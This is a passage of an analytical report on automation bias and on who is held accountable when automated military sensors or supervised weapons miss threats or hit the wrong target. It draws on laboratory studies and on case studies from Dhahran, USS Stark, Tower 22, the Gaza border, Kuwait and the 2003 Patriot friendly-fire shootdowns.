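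Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of the unannounced events (r = 0.44) and followed more of its wrong instructions. This fits the idea that people treat an aid as a colleague who has taken over part of the job. But the students answered the question after the flights, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their errors to themselves.

Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the other instruments were always right. Skitka wanted to know whether people notice such a conflict and side with the machine, or never look for it. In a follow-up, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while its gauges indicated a fire in the other, and were told how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for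 the computer and mostly chose the more reliable source. This suggests that many commission errors happen because people don't check the other instruments, although choosing between two facts on a page is much easier than finding the second one during a flight.

### Advice about whom to attack

In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants identified enemy fighters and civilians in images and decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, which made their performance much worse. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and making it more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

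The most detailed evidence from future officers is less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shapes of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

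In the easier rounds, the picture contained enough information to determine the right answer. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer in these rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These figures include disagreements in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public would follow wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

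The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the disagreements, compared with 45.1% for the public, so both groups erred far more often by rejecting correct advice than by following incorrect advice. Some may have rejected correct advice because they distrusted the AI, and others because they felt sure of their first answer.

Cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment accounts for this, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also tested in 2025, and the public in 2022. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

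The public sample came from an earlier study of 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew most. An operator with a little knowledge might therefore be more prone to automation bias than one with none, though comparing different people can't show how one person would change with experience.

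The robot study and the cadet study may have had different results because of how much participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, cadets could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made identification uncertain. Neither study varied who would answer for a mistake, so neither shows whether people deferred because they felt less responsible.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) measured how responsible people felt for decisions made with an AI. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack when civilians might be hurt. Advice from an aggressive or a cautious AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI. An indirect measure of agency, the sense of having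 caused an outcome, rose in the difficult cases. Operators may therefore feel less responsible for a strike while still feeling that they carried it out.

People may use advice less carefully than they say they do. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. Some said it was useful for information but not for advice. These accounts may be sincere, but the students in the circuit-board study also sincerely reported searching hard, and those working after the robot still missed a third of the unmarked faults.

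### Fear of blame

Making one person clearly answerable can also cause problems. Operators who expect to take the blame might hesitate, reject a useful aid or follow it just to have an excuse. Hall (2015) reviews research on accountability and describes a "dark side" that includes wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. These findings don't concern automation, so we have to infer what might happen when an operator supervises a gun and a classifier.

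Operators may plausibly hesitate when responsibility is unclear, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame a harmful failure to act less than an equally harmful action. An operator in the loop, who must approve each shot, therefore has a reason to hold fire if he worries about blame, which risks letting a threat through. On the loop, where the gun fires unless the operator stops it, the same reluctance to act would let it fire. But the research is about how people judge inaction, not how long frightened operators take to decide. A commander at a base whose purpose is to stop drones might also blame inaction more harshly than a stranger would.

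There is much better evidence that people refuse good advice, as the cadets did, but fear may have little to do with it. The overconfident students in the ResQu experiments also interfered with an aid that performed better than they did, although they risked only points. To test whether fear matters, an experimenter would need to give people the same aid and change only the penalty for a mistake.

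The idea that people follow a machine to have an excuse if things go wrong has some indirect support. Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between users and the harm they do, especially when they see the computer as a legitimate authority. This fits Skitka's study, in which off-loading responsibility correlated with following wrong instructions. But Cummings offers an argument rather than an experiment, and a moral buffer isn't quite the same as deliberately seeking an excuse.

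The accountability experiments seem to suggest the opposite, because participants who had to answer for their performance made fewer errors. That may depend on what they expected to be asked. Suppose the base commander demands a written explanation whenever an operator overrides the classifier, but never when an operator agrees with it. Agreeing is then safer for the operator's career, even when it is worse for whoever is flying the drone. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may also require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. The mistake then lies with the people who wrote the procedure, and an operator who obeys it isn't showing automation bias.

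### From less checking to a miss, and from deference to a wrongful engagement

When the classifier misses a hostile drone, the base depends on someone noticing it without an alert. Suppose 100 hostile drones approach over several years and the classifier misses 16, as it would with a d' of 2 and the halfway threshold. If the operator catches unflagged drones as often as the students working alone caught unmarked faults, about 2.5 of the 16 will get through. If the operator does only as well as the students who followed the robot, about 5.4 will. The real numbers could be very different, because the students were checking circuit boards rather than night video. But the example shows how the number of drones that get through can more than double even when the classifier gets no worse. Adding the duty officer as a second watcher would help less than expected if both the officer and the operator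 relax.

With the operator in the loop, a wrongful engagement usually begins with a false alarm that the operator accepts. At the same threshold, 1,000 objects, ten of them hostile, would produce about 157 false alarms. An operator who followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did would approve fire on about 13 harmless objects. At the public's rate, the number would be about 29. These estimates may be too low, because participants in the aircraft experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the operator at the base sees the alert before forming a judgment.

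Time pressure would probably make this worse by leaving no time to look at the video properly or phone the duty officer. The effect of time pressure alone is hard to estimate from the aircraft experiment, because the difficulty of a round depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft participants could see. Still, Skitka's students chose sensibly when they could see both sources of evidence, whereas an operator with 30 seconds and three alerts may never check the second.

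When the operator is on the loop, failing to check a false alarm is enough to cause a wrongful engagement. Deference can also cause a miss if the operator sees something suspicious on the video but accepts the classifier's label of "harmless".

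## Who answered when an automated sensor missed a threat?

When a sensor misses a threat in a laboratory study, the participant loses a few points at most. When a miss has killed people, armed forces have usually held an inquiry. Responsibility then depends largely on whether the sensor detected nothing or gave a warning that nobody acted on. An operator can't respond to an alert that never came, but somebody else may be responsible for its absence.

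### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Six batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles protected the area's airfields and seaports, but Alpha Battery, which was responsible for the air base, did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Software Problem* (1992), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

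When a Patriot's radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then searches only a limited region, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. An error in the time moves the gate away from the target.

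The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To turn the count into seconds, the computer had to multiply it by 0.1, which has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal. In binary, a tenth is

0.000110011001100110011001100…

and the pattern never ends. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. GAO's figures match a cut after 23 binary places, which leaves 838,860/8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. For each tenth of a second that passed, the converted time therefore fell behind by

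0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours, it was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

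The shifts in GAO's table imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a Scud's approximate speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, or 137 metres in the table. The gate shifted that far after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100.

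### Who owned the instruction to restart?

The Patriot's designers had meant it to move around Europe and operate for only a few hours at each site, but in the Gulf the batteries mostly stayed in one place. The Army had two weeks' warning of the fault. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down unexpectedly.

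Army officials could have worked out a time limit from the Israeli figure. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours. They did not do so. They considered the Israeli experience unusual and assumed that other crews ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time.

They did correct the software, and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February, the Project Office told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The office did not tell them how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

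In the meantime, crews could have solved the problem by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A crew that restarted every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and lost only about 0.3% of its watch time.

Nobody seems to have taken responsibility for that instruction. The Project Office had the data to set a limit but thought detailed guidance was unnecessary, because it assumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The crew could restart the computer, but the message gave them no reason to think a restart was urgent, or even that it would help. It would be unfair to blame a crew for exceeding a limit nobody had told them about. Most of the role responsibility probably belonged to the Project Office, since it alone had both the Israeli data and a channel to every user.

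GAO blames no individual, reports no discipline and does not mention the manufacturer. Its task was to find out whether software had caused the failure and what the Army had done to fix it. Its investigators checked the Army's explanation against the program, so the account of the clock error is well founded. It is less certain that an accurate clock would have saved the soldiers, because a battery can track a missile and still fail to destroy it.

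### Eight minutes aboard USS Stark

The crew of the American frigate USS Stark had a working radar picture of the aircraft that attacked them. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) has released with its opinions blacked out. The U.S. Naval Institute considers it more authoritative than a parallel congressional inquiry, because the Navy cross-examined all the participants while the congressional staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

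An American radar plane had been following the Mirage, and another ship was passing on the jet's position every few minutes. The tactical action officer ran Stark's combat information centre, the room where the crew watched the radar and controlled the weapons.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain tells the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on the Mirage |
| 20:50 | The operator of the close-in gun goes to the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
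| 20:57 | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 21:01 | Stark's own radar detects the Mirage, and a sailor starts tracking it continuously |
| 21:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a petty officer asks to radio a warning. The tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile. The tactical action officer sees the turn on radar and sends for the captain |
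| 21:08 | The Mirage fires its second missile. The crew radios warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit |

The tactical action officer and others on watch had assumed that the Mirage would fly past harmlessly, no closer than 11 nautical miles, and were preparing to collect data for the report they would have to write about it. But an Exocet had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, so the ship would have been well within reach even at 11. The ship's officers had heard in briefings that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

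The Phalanx, a close-in gun designed to shoot down missiles, stayed on stand-by throughout. It would do nothing until somebody changed that setting, and the sailor assigned to operate it was away from his post. The ship's automatic detection and tracking system was also out of order. The captain had not formally reported that fault or an intermittent one in the gun. At 21:07 a lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which the crew at first took for something on the surface. When he reported an inbound missile two minutes later, the message reached the bridge and a sailor in the combat information centre, but not the tactical action officer a few steps away.

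Duties aboard Stark were mostly clear on paper. The executive officer, who was second in command, had written authority to direct or relieve the tactical action officer in an emergency. He entered the combat information centre about five minutes before the first missile hit, to discuss an administrative matter, and waited because the tactical action officer looked busy. He never asked what was happening. When an ensign came to take over the vacant weapons control console, the executive officer was sitting at it and had to get up. Having a second person with full override authority added nothing to the ship's safety, as the experiments on pairs would predict if each person assumes that the other is handling the problem.

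The tactical action officer and two others on watch believed the ship was at alert level "white", while the captain believed it was at the higher level, "yellow". The captain may therefore have gone to his cabin thinking the watch was readier than it was.

Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the tactical action officer, Basil Moncrief. According to the newspaper's *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, Admiral Frank Kelso gave both men letters of reprimand instead. Brindel retired at a lower rank, which reduced his lifetime pension by about $100,000, and Moncrief resigned without a pension. Both acknowledged in writing that they were accountable for the ship's inadequate protection.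 The Navy handled the executive officer's case separately because the allegations against him were less serious.

Kelso listed his reasons, which was unusual for such a proceeding. They included the unexpected source of the attack, the two officers' heroism in saving the ship and the distress that long trials would cause the families. Only the first has much to do with whether the officers should have prevented the attack. The others concern how severely to punish them, so anyone who judges the failure by the final penalty will probably underestimate it.

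Iraq apologised, and Sharp recommended that the United States claim compensation for the deaths, injuries and damage to the ship. Blaming Stark's officers for failing to defend the ship ended two careers, but it did not excuse Iraq, which could still owe compensation for the same deaths.

### The radar return at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Within days, The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported the military's first assessment, that the drone had probably flown too low for anyone to detect. The Army's full investigation found otherwise. The Army withheld over half of the investigation's report, which is more than 4,500 pages long, but The Washington Post (2025) obtained enough to reconstruct that morning's events.

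Just past four o'clock, the base received an intelligence report that local militias had discussed a drone attack on social media. The second in command told the watch team to "stay vigilant". At 5:31, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The team was watching an American drone come in to land, and the base's powerful surveillance camera was pointed at it too. Four minutes later, the attacking drone hit the living quarters, where soldiers were asleep. More than 70 people were injured.

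The watch team told investigators that they had not seen the drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had taken for birds or considered too far away to matter. The radars did not classify what they detected, so the team had to do it themselves, in the middle of a 12-hour night shift. It isn't clear whether one of the two objects was the drone, but the investigation blamed the team and its leaders for failing to assess the object that appeared on the radar.

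The soldiers at Tower 22 may not have been able to stop the drone. The base had electronic jammers but no weapon that could shoot a drone down. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters for the region, had refused the base's request for one because the only one available was needed for training in the United States. It also refused a request for a better radar. But a warning to take cover required no weapon, and four minutes would have given many people time to reach a bunker.

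No one gave that order. Investigators found inadequate drills, poor training and confusion in the operations centre about roles and responsibilities. An enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge at night, although the Army considered night the most likely time for an attack. The crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", according to the report. This is some of the best real-world evidence that unclear authority can contribute to a missed threat. However, the crew were also exhausted and distracted, and people may be more likely to remember feeling powerless after they have failed to act.

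The Army told one dead soldier's family that four officers faced disciplinary action. The investigation does not name them or describe their punishments, so outsiders can't tell whether they ran the watch, commanded the base or refused its requests. Investigators criticised the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk", yet the headquarters that turned down the requests for the weapon and the radar had also judged the risk low. Afterwards, the Army cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and increased training.

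### Blinded sensors on the Gaza border

Israel's barrier around Gaza combined surveillance equipment, remote-controlled machine guns and an underground wall to block tunnels. Officials called it the "Iron Wall" after a billion-dollar upgrade in 2021, according to PBS. Israeli military figures published by JNS, a Jewish news agency, show that about 5,500 attackers led by Hamas crossed it through 114 breaches on 7 October 2023, under cover of 3,889 rockets and 57 drones. They killed more than 1,200 people.

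The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* describes how drones and snipers quickly disabled the cameras and guns. After that, the sensors could show very little. But before the attack, the soldiers who watched the border cameras, known as lookouts, had reported unusual movements on the Gaza side. A military inquiry found that these reports reached the division's command, its intelligence officer and the regional commanders, according to Israel National News. The division did not interpret the movements as preparations for an attack.

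Another alert came a few hours beforehand. The surveillance rooms received orders to scan suspicious structures in Gaza, and infantry received orders to stay away from the fence. Two of the area's five surveillance balloons were not working. The air force also knew of unusual aerial activity that night, but Israel Hayom (2025) reports that nobody in the air force or intelligence connected it with the other signs.

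Military Intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan, "Jericho Wall", in 2022, but senior officers still regarded Hamas as a secondary threat. More cameras would probably not have changed their minds. Confidence in the barrier also led the military to station fewer troops along it, according to an account of the findings in Ynet, an Israeli news site. Researchers see similar reliance in individual operators, but here a whole army seems to have assumed that the fence was safe because it was quiet. When the sensors stopped working, too few soldiers were there to take over. Ynet's *IDF probe* describes an inquiry into the Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers and commanders died in the surrounding fighting. Its troops had prepared mainly for disturbances at the fence and had never adequately trained for a large raid.

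The lookouts died as a result, sixteen of them at the Nahal Oz base, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. The military's inquiry found that their surveillance room was vulnerable because Hamas could see it from Gaza and had collected a lot of information about it.

Official consequences took more than two years. In November 2025, the military's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, removed the former heads of intelligence, operations and the southern command from reserve duty. Reuters (2025) notes that the generals had already resigned from active service, so the practical penalty was small. Zamir also dismissed the Gaza division's former intelligence officer, a lieutenant colonel. The air force commander received a reprimand directly related to the sensors, because a review committee had criticised the air force's preparedness for the drones and powered gliders that destroyed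 surveillance systems on the border. Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7* reports that another general, Shlomi Binder, who headed the Operations Division during the attack and had since become chief of Military Intelligence, also received a reprimand but could finish his term.

The military closed its inquiries on 4 October 2026. At the event where this was announced, Zamir honoured a warrant officer, identified only as "V.", who had warned before the attack that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault (JNS, *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military*, 2026). The political leadership has not faced an equivalent inquiry. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reported six days after the announcement that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had repeatedly called for an investigation without establishing one, and that politicians were still arguing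 about who should appoint its members.

### An undetected drone in Kuwait

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait, and killed six soldiers. It was the deadliest attack on American troops in the war, and it is the clearest case of a sensor detecting nothing. The Army's report found that the drone was not detected by radar "or other defensive measures" and that no alarm sounded, according to AP's *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

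The soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at seven that morning. At about 9:38, a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone struck about 20 minutes later. ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* reports that some of them heard a strange sound for around ten seconds before the strike. The public accounts do not explain who decided to give the all-clear or what that person could see. If the decision depended on an empty radar screen, the soldiers were told to leave shelter because the sensor had detected nothing, and nobody watching for alerts could then have corrected the decision.

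Commanders had moved the operations centre to the port to spread out forces that Iran might target, and they thought Iran was unlikely to attack a commercial port. Wounded soldiers told AP that commanders had received warnings about the building, which had wooden sides and was especially vulnerable to drones. Officers also said two generals went ahead with the move despite knowing that the port lacked defences against drones. The Army's report says "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, but some of its sworn statements describe shortcomings.

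The released parts of the report recommend commendations for the soldiers' response, but no discipline. AP's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* cites an American official as saying that investigators set out to determine the facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The lack of recommended discipline is therefore weak evidence that nobody did anything wrong. However, the Army found no sign that the drone was detected, which suggests that no operator ignored an alert.

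### Operator, commander, maker or nobody?

| Miss | What the sensors provided | Who could still have acted | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | A continuous track of the aircraft | Tactical action officer, executive officer, captain | Two reprimands, two careers over |
| Dhahran, 1991 | No track, because the radar looked in the wrong place | Project Office, by setting a restart limit | None in GAO's report |
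| Gaza border, 2023 | Reports of unusual movements, then failure under attack | Division, intelligence and operations commanders | Dismissals and reprimands, but no state commission |
| Tower 22, 2024 | An unidentified object, four minutes before impact | Watch team and base leaders | Discipline for four unnamed officers |
| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Nothing | Commanders, when choosing and protecting the site | No discipline recommended |

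Officers faced consequences in all three cases where a sensor or its operator had provided a warning, and in neither of the two cases where the radar gave no usable track. This is partly understandable, because when a radar records a contact at 21:01, investigators can identify who was on watch. A decision to manage without a better radar may matter just as much, but it involves more people, and each of them can usually point to a shortage or a reasonable estimate of the risk.

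Five cases can't establish a rule, especially as the inquiries had different purposes. Sharp's investigation named four of Stark's officers as formal parties at the outset. GAO was looking for a software fault and found one. If Congress had asked it who should have told the crews to restart their systems, the report on Dhahran might have named individuals.

None of the inquiries led to a known penalty for a manufacturer. At Dhahran, the Army's own project office maintained the faulty software, so the Army was itself partly the maker. The services are not known to have punished the junior people at the screens either, although the Tower 22 investigation heavily criticised the watch crew. By contrast, prosecutors charged the civilian safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

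The people held responsible were mostly commanders, but often those closest to the event. It seems fair that Brindel answered for a ship he had allowed to sail with unreported faults. It is harder to judge whether the right commanders answered for Tower 22, because the Army has not said who they were or who refused the radar.

Of the five inquiries, all but GAO's were also military investigations of the military. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, whom the Port Shuaiba drone wounded, has asked Congress for an outside investigation, and Israel's experience gives his request some support. According to Ynet, a committee under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the Israeli military's own inquiries into 7 October and judged only nine thorough and reliable. It found five too poor to learn from, including the one on the night before the attack, when commanders still had warnings to act on.

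## Who answered when a supervised weapon hit the wrong target?

Investigators usually learn fairly quickly who fired in a wrongful engagement, whereas after a missed threat they have to work out who could have acted. Knowing who fired does not necessarily lead to punishment. When American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew, US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, reported no disciplinary action in either case.

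The Patriot could run with an operator in the loop, in its semi-automatic mode, or on the loop, in its automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes both modes, drawing on more than 35 years of experience with the system, much of it as an Army psychologist. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked in lower and more crowded skies, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews were instructed not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Patriot seemed to do well against Scuds despite the failure at Dhahran. Hawley unsuccessfully argued for caution in 1992.

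### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which shared evidence with the US Army's inquiry.

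The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The computer had compared the Tornado's flight profile with criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The criteria were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

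A radio system called identification friend or foe (IFF) should have corrected the mistake. A ground station sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent an encrypted signal (Mode 4), but the Tornado didn't reply. Its IFF had passed a check before the engines started, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry ruled out that the airmen had switched the IFF off over Iraq and forgotten to turn it back on, a possibility raised in Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*.

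The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They couldn't see the wider airspace, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning. According to *Army of None*, only three people were in the command trailer, because the others were guarding the perimeter after a grenade attack on a nearby base. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training had to make the decision.

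She had about a minute to decide whether to fire. She asked the other Patriot units over the radio whether they could see the missile, and none could, but their radars may have been in the wrong place to detect it. If she held fire and the missile was real, it could destroy the radar and perhaps kill her crew. If she had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but nothing on the screen indicated this. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little of that training on false alarms.

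The battery was in semi-automatic mode and would not have fired without her approval, so her approval was a necessary cause of the deaths. But almost all the information she based it on came from the Patriot, and she learned very little from the one independent check she managed to make.

The British inquiry named eight contributory factors. Five concerned the Patriot: its classification criteria, the rules for firing at anti-radiation missiles, the crew's doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The other three were the fault in the Tornado's IFF, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF. Aircrew had a procedure for IFF failure, but they could follow it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

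*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it found that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Following a bad rule may excuse a lieutenant, but it doesn't excuse whoever approved the rule, and neither account identifies who that was.

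The lieutenant stayed at her post while the Army investigated. *Army of None* reports that her battery made about 45% of the war's successful ballistic missile engagements, some of them after it had shot down the Tornado. Removing her immediately would have taken a working crew out of the defence before anyone knew whether she had done anything wrong, though it might have looked like accountability.

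### The F-16 that fired first

A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. He thought the radar belonged to an Iraqi air-defence battery and fired an anti-radiation missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile knocked out the radar and hurt nobody. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with the battery, saw a flash of white light and thought Iraqi mortars were attacking. This was the only one of the three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriots in which there was a real anti-radiation missile.

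*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software development contributes to military accidents, reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," one F-16 pilot recalled in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. A classifier that often mistakes friends for enemies can cause friendly fire without launching anything, because the people it targets may fire on it.

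### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added two safeguards. Batteries had to use the semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles and keep their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made the launchers ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement. But many batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. Once the launchers were ready, a battery in that mode would fire at anything its computer classified as a ballistic missile.

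On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, a ballistic missile appeared on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who supervised several batteries, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Two missiles launched at once. There was no ballistic missile, but the two missiles, each guided by its own seeker on the final approach, found an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

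| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| Last human step before firing | Approving the shot | Making the launchers ready |
| If nobody took that step | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| If somebody took it | One engagement, as intended | Automatic fire, which the director did not intend |
| Aircraft's IFF | Silent | Working |

The accounts differ on what the radars had tracked. Hawley and Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describe a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The Army had placed its batteries along the road to Baghdad instead of spreading them over an area, so their radars may have overlapped. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds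 U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). *Machine Failing* suggests that both accounts could be partly right, because when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false ballistic missile track.

If that happened, the second battery's report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. But radars that interfere with each other don't give independent reports, and neither do the operator and the classifier at the invented base, because they share a camera.

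Accounts of the order also differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC report, quotes the official summary as saying that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that soldiers violated procedures in doing so. That wording fits Hawley's account better because it describes an order about readiness that had the effect of an order to fire.

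The operators may have had some warning that the missile could be false, though *Army of None* holds that they could not have known it was. The report of Riggs's time with a Patriot battery also described operators seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. If word of these had reached the battalion by 2 April, the tactical director would have had a reason to doubt the track, though perhaps not enough time to act on it.

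An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after the missiles launched. Hawley considers this hindsight because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004, 20 months after White's death, Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. This suggests the director never received the reprimand, although the Army can issue a reprimand as an administrative measure rather than a punishment. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters he did not hold the "young men" responsible and wanted no one punished.

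### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. *Machine Failing* and *Army of None* both give 25% because they add the F-16 incident and count three out of 12. The lower figure better measures how often a Patriot fired at the wrong target, since the battery in the F-16 incident never fired.

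The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon on technology, compared the errors with the amount of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 friendly aircraft per enemy missile. There were two shootdowns, or one per 20,500 sorties. Because many batteries could observe the same aircraft, there were millions of chances to make a mistake.

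A very accurate classifier can still give unreliable alarms under these conditions. Suppose it recognises all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about 4.1 false alarms, so 31% of its missile alarms would be wrong:

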